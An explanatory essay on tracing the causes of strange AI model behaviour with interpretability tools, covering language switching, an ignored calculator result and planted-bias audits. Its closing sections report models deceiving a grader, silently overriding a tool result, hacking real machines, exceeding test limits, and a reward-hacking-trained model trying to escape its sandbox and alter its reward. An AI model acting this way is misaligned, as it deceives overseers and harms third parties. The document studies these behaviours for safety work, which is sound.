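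The NLA result is an improvement, but at least 85% of the audits without training data still failed. The NLA also had two advantages that an investigator might lack. First, the researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Second, the NLA started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained what the fictional documents had taught.

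That second advantage hardly matters for an audit, since the planted knowledge is in the model either way. It matters more for explaining a single reply, because an NLA can add associations of its own. We could check this by applying the NLA to replies that none of the 47 habits affected and counting how often it still mentions reward models.

### Do results on planted links carry over to natural ones?

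Planted links can be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When they added this difference back at greater strength, a model trained on the baking facts responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about baking cakes.

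An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only send up to 50 prompts did so for 39%. Broad training for chat left little or no trace of this kind. When the experimenters mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject, but some models also learned the planted facts less well.

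A tool may therefore succeed on a model with a planted association because the narrow training used to plant it left traces in nearly everything the model computes. We shouldn't expect similar traces in a model that learned to connect yellow with school buses from pages scattered through an enormous amount of other text.

Results from one planted model don't always carry over to another. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. On the second group, agents did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than with chat alone.

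On the other hand, some planted links are harder to find than natural ones. Those researchers trained their models to hide their behaviour, and presumably nobody has trained a model to hide a link between yellow and school buses. A natural link reinforced by thousands of pages may also be stronger than one planted by a short round of fine-tuning. The methods have also succeeded outside planted tests. NLA descriptions of the Russian reply led Anthropic to faulty training data that nobody had planted as a test. One such success shows that the method can work, but not how often it does.

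Failing to find planted links therefore counts against a method more than finding them counts in its favour. For a more realistic test, researchers could scatter a few hundred documents that link, say, teal with ferry pilots through a model's ordinary pretraining text. They would train a second model on the same text with the colour changed in those documents. Investigators who didn't know which model was which would then look for the link between teal and ferry pilots in both. With enough such pairs, we could count how often a method finds the link where it exists and how often it reports the link where it doesn't.

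## What does a full investigation of one strange response look like?

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Nobody had planted this habit, so the researchers who investigated it had no known answer to check their findings against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists the switching among the behaviours the company studied before release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described how they traced it.

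### From a Russian reply to faulty training data

The message that got the Russian reply mentioned vodka, but two results count against the idea that this word triggered an association with Russia. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They also ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on the conversation, and its descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka".

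A language model reads forwards, so if it represented the user as Russian before it reached "vodka", something earlier must have caused this. The descriptions suggested that subtle, misleading cues had led the model to treat the user's first language as really being Russian.

The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They searched the NLA's descriptions for language names. In all five, the language the model would switch to appeared in the descriptions well before the switch, and other foreign languages almost never appeared.

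These mentions often began before anything in the prompt could justify them, so the researchers suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. They thought someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found training examples that matched this description.

### How such examples could teach the habit

Fine-tuning makes each example's reply more likely after its prompt. If the prompt was translated from Russian into English but the reply is in Russian, the model can predict the reply's language only from traces of Russian that remain in the prompt, such as unusual word order. Training on these examples would therefore strengthen any link between such traces and a Russian reply.

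An invented calculation shows how a small amount of faulty data could matter. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 fine-tuning examples has an English prompt and a Russian reply. A certain turn of phrase occurs in 20% of these prompts, but in only 0.1% of prompts with English replies. Among all the prompts that contain the phrase, the share with Russian replies is

(0.0001 × 0.2) / (0.0001 × 0.2 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.02

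Now suppose that a second phrase is just as common in each group and occurs independently of the first. Among prompts that contain both, the share is

(0.0001 × 0.2²) / (0.0001 × 0.2² + 0.9999 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.80

A model that learned these frequencies would almost always answer English prompts in English, but it would usually answer in Russian when both phrases appeared, even if no single word looked Russian. Replacing "vodka" might make no difference.

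### How strong is the evidence in the Russian case?

The champagne test is good evidence that the Russian reply didn't require the word "vodka". But "vodka" could still have made a Russian reply more likely, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how often the model replied in Russian with each word. They also don't identify which earlier words cued the reply. Something in the prompt presumably did, since the model didn't answer every English message in Russian, but the evidence for any particular cue is weak.

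The evidence about mechanism is better. If the NLA had named one of ten languages at random in each conversation, it would have matched all five replies about once in 100,000 attempts. We can therefore rule out chance, but an NLA can add associations of its own. The researchers say they typically build NLAs from versions of Claude from the start or early stages of reinforcement learning, and such a version may already have learned the link to Russian from the faulty examples.

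All five conversations also ended in a switch of language, so we would want to know how often the NLA mentions Russian in similar conversations that stay in English. The researchers did make a comparison like this when they used an NLA to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They ran the same search on 50 ordinary coding sessions, and it flagged only two, both about designing tests.

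Even if the model represented the user as Russian, this representation might not have caused the reply. The paper's account of the case doesn't include a test that suppresses it to see whether the model goes back to English.

The researchers predicted mismatched translations before they found them, which is better evidence of the habit's origin than an unplanned search would give, since anyone who searches a large dataset for something odd will find it. However, they don't report how many faulty examples there were, or any test in which they retrained the model without them. The faulty examples are therefore a likely source of the habit, but we don't know how much of the switching they caused.

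That test would take less compute than retraining the model from scratch, because the examples came from fine-tuning. Anthropic could start from the version before fine-tuning and repeat only the later training. It could also check whether the model switched more often to languages with more faulty examples.

If the researchers are right, a learned association from signs of translation to the original language produced the Russian reply. The word "vodka", which most people would have guessed was the trigger, was at most a minor cue.

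### When the model ignored its calculator

In another case from the same paper, a learned association would have been the wrong explanation for the model's response. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

According to the system prompt, the user couldn't see the tool's output for security reasons, but the model still had to report results accurately. One hypothesis is that the mention of hidden output triggered an association with secrecy, which led the model to conceal the result.

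The NLA's descriptions suggested a simpler explanation, that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later reused that answer. The researchers checked this by tracing an attribution graph, which showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When the model gave its final answer, these features outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's output. So 491 came from a calculation, and we don't need a stored link between secrecy and a certain kind of answer to explain it.

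The descriptions did mention deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. This is plausible, but NLAs can miss things. In a blackmail evaluation, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention this.

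The graph is better evidence for where 491 came from than for why the model gave it instead of the tool's 492. Training may have taught the model to rely on its own arithmetic over a tool's, or to avoid mentioning disagreements. To test whether the model reused its own calculation, we could change the problem so that the right answer is 481 and leave the tool's output at 492. If the model uses its own calculation, it should now say 481. We could also suppress the features for 91 in the original run and see whether the model reports 492.

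### When the model kept giving an answer it had rejected

The paper's appendix describes a third case, which the researchers informally call answer thrashing. Opus 4.6 repeatedly got 24 when working through a maths problem but wrote 48 each time it gave the answer. Its text sounded increasingly frustrated.

The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems whose training examples gave the wrong answer. They investigated with an NLA and say its descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to its origin in the training data. A learned association is the right kind of explanation here, because the model had learned to link this problem to 48, and that link competed with its working, which led to 24.

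In the Russian case, the NLA's descriptions suggested the faulty translations, whereas here the researchers had a theory before they read any descriptions. A reader who expects to find memorisation may give too much weight to a vague mention of it. But we can also test the theory without the descriptions. If we ask for the answer without any working, the model should often say 48. If we change the numbers but keep the wording, it may still tend towards 48, even though the right answer is different.

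The model's own text could also keep the mistake going. Once it has written "48" several times, those tokens make another "48" more likely, so we should test the first "48" separately from the later ones.

### A procedure for a new case

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Steps 1 to 5 test dependence, 6 to 8 test mechanism, and 9 and 10 test origin.

1. Save everything that could have affected the reply, including the system prompt, the model's version, the sampling settings, any written reasoning and the output of any tools. Companies withdraw old versions, so this may be impossible later.
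2. Decide which replies count as the same, and run the prompt again, perhaps 100 times. "Mostly in Russian" is easy to count. If the reply never recurs, it was probably rare even under this prompt, and the later steps will need far more runs.
3. Write down the suspected cue and link, at least two rival explanations, and a result that would count against each. For the Russian reply, one rival is an instruction in the system prompt to answer in Russian.
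4. Find the first place where the reply becomes strange, and score the parts of the text before it. This also limits the cost of step 6. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.
5. Replace the suspected cue in several ways, and compare the results with those of harmless rewordings. Then add the cue to an ordinary prompt to see whether it is enough on its own.
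6. Read the activations before the strange part begins, starting with a tool that receives no hint. If we ask a model trained to answer questions about activations whether the user seems Russian, the question itself may prompt it to say yes. Include similar conversations that got normal replies, and don't tell the person who reads the descriptions which are which.
7. Suppress the suspected concept in the original run, or swap it for another. Compare this with random changes of the same size, and check that the model can still write Russian on request.
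8. Predict what the link should do in new prompts, and test the predictions.
9. Run the prompt on versions of the model from before and after each stage of training. Describe the data that could have taught the link, and only then search for it.
10. Retrain from the last version without the habit, leaving out the suspect examples. Do the same with equally many random examples left out.

After a failed test, we often return to an earlier step. The champagne test would have ended an investigation of "vodka" at step 5, but the readings at step 6 suggested that the cue came earlier in the message. We would then have returned to step 5 and edited the words before "vodka".

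Investigators can practise on models with deliberately planted faults. In a blind exercise, Anthropic had one team train a model with a known fault (the model trained on 52 fictional biases) and gave it to four other teams with a sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, the teams were told about one of the model's odd behaviours and had to explain its root cause. Someone who starts from a single strange reply is in a similar position.

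### What each level of access allows

How far an investigator can get depends on what the developer makes available:

| Access | Dependence | Mechanism | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | We can edit the prompt and count replies, but rare replies need many runs | Edited prompts can rule out copying and some kinds of inference | We can get hints, for example by asking other companies' models |
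| Chat and output probabilities | We can measure even rare replies in a few runs, unless the model reasons first | No better than chat | No better than chat |
| Open weights | We can also use gradients to score every token | We can use probes, patching, steering and attribution graphs | We can fine-tune a copy to see whether suspect text could create the link |
| Weights and training data | No better than open weights | No better than open weights | We can search the data, estimate influence and, with enough computing power, retrain |

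Someone with only chat access could have run the champagne test and shown that "vodka" wasn't necessary. But they couldn't have discovered that the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, or found the mismatched translations. They also might not have had a chance to try, since the switching appeared in early versions of the model.

Access to output probabilities helps only with measuring dependence. In the Russian case, it would have let us measure how each edit changes the probability that the reply starts with a Russian word, without running the prompt hundreds of times.

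### How developers use these investigations

Developers have the most access to their models, and they increasingly use it to find out why those models misbehave. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team announced a year earlier.

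One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the training of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had to write a program without using macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written text did not.

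The other reason is a series of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. Next, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

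The investigators then had to work out what each model had thought its target was. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a stranger's machine. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026) reports that the model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target made for the exercise. The other 21% accepted that the machine was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. These answers fit the earlier reasoning, so they are more believable than an explanation alone would be. But if the model could see that reasoning when it answered, the two are not independent evidence.

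A separate incident shows why investigators also need to look at ordinary runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had given the model internet access in this test, so access alone can't explain why those nine runs differed from the other 34. We would have to find where the runs diverged and what was in the text at that point.

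Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor security and on two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those two tendencies are broad, so no single word in a prompt can test them the way "champagne" tested "vodka".

Anthropic did run a training experiment on one possible origin of such behaviour, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). In reinforcement learning, environments set tasks and score the results, and a flawed environment can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its restricted test system, attack other companies' infrastructure and change its own reward. Neither the same model before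 this training nor Anthropic's released models had behaved in comparably dangerous ways.

This experiment goes further than the published account of the Russian case, because Anthropic changed the training and observed the result. It is strong evidence that flawed environments can create dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic added suspect training instead of removing it, and the experimental model was probably trained on far more flawed tasks than a normal model would be. A review had found faults in just over 10% of the environments the company was using. To find out whether those faults contributed to the incidents, Anthropic would have to retrain one of the models involved without the faulty environments and repeat the cybersecurity tests in a sealed network.
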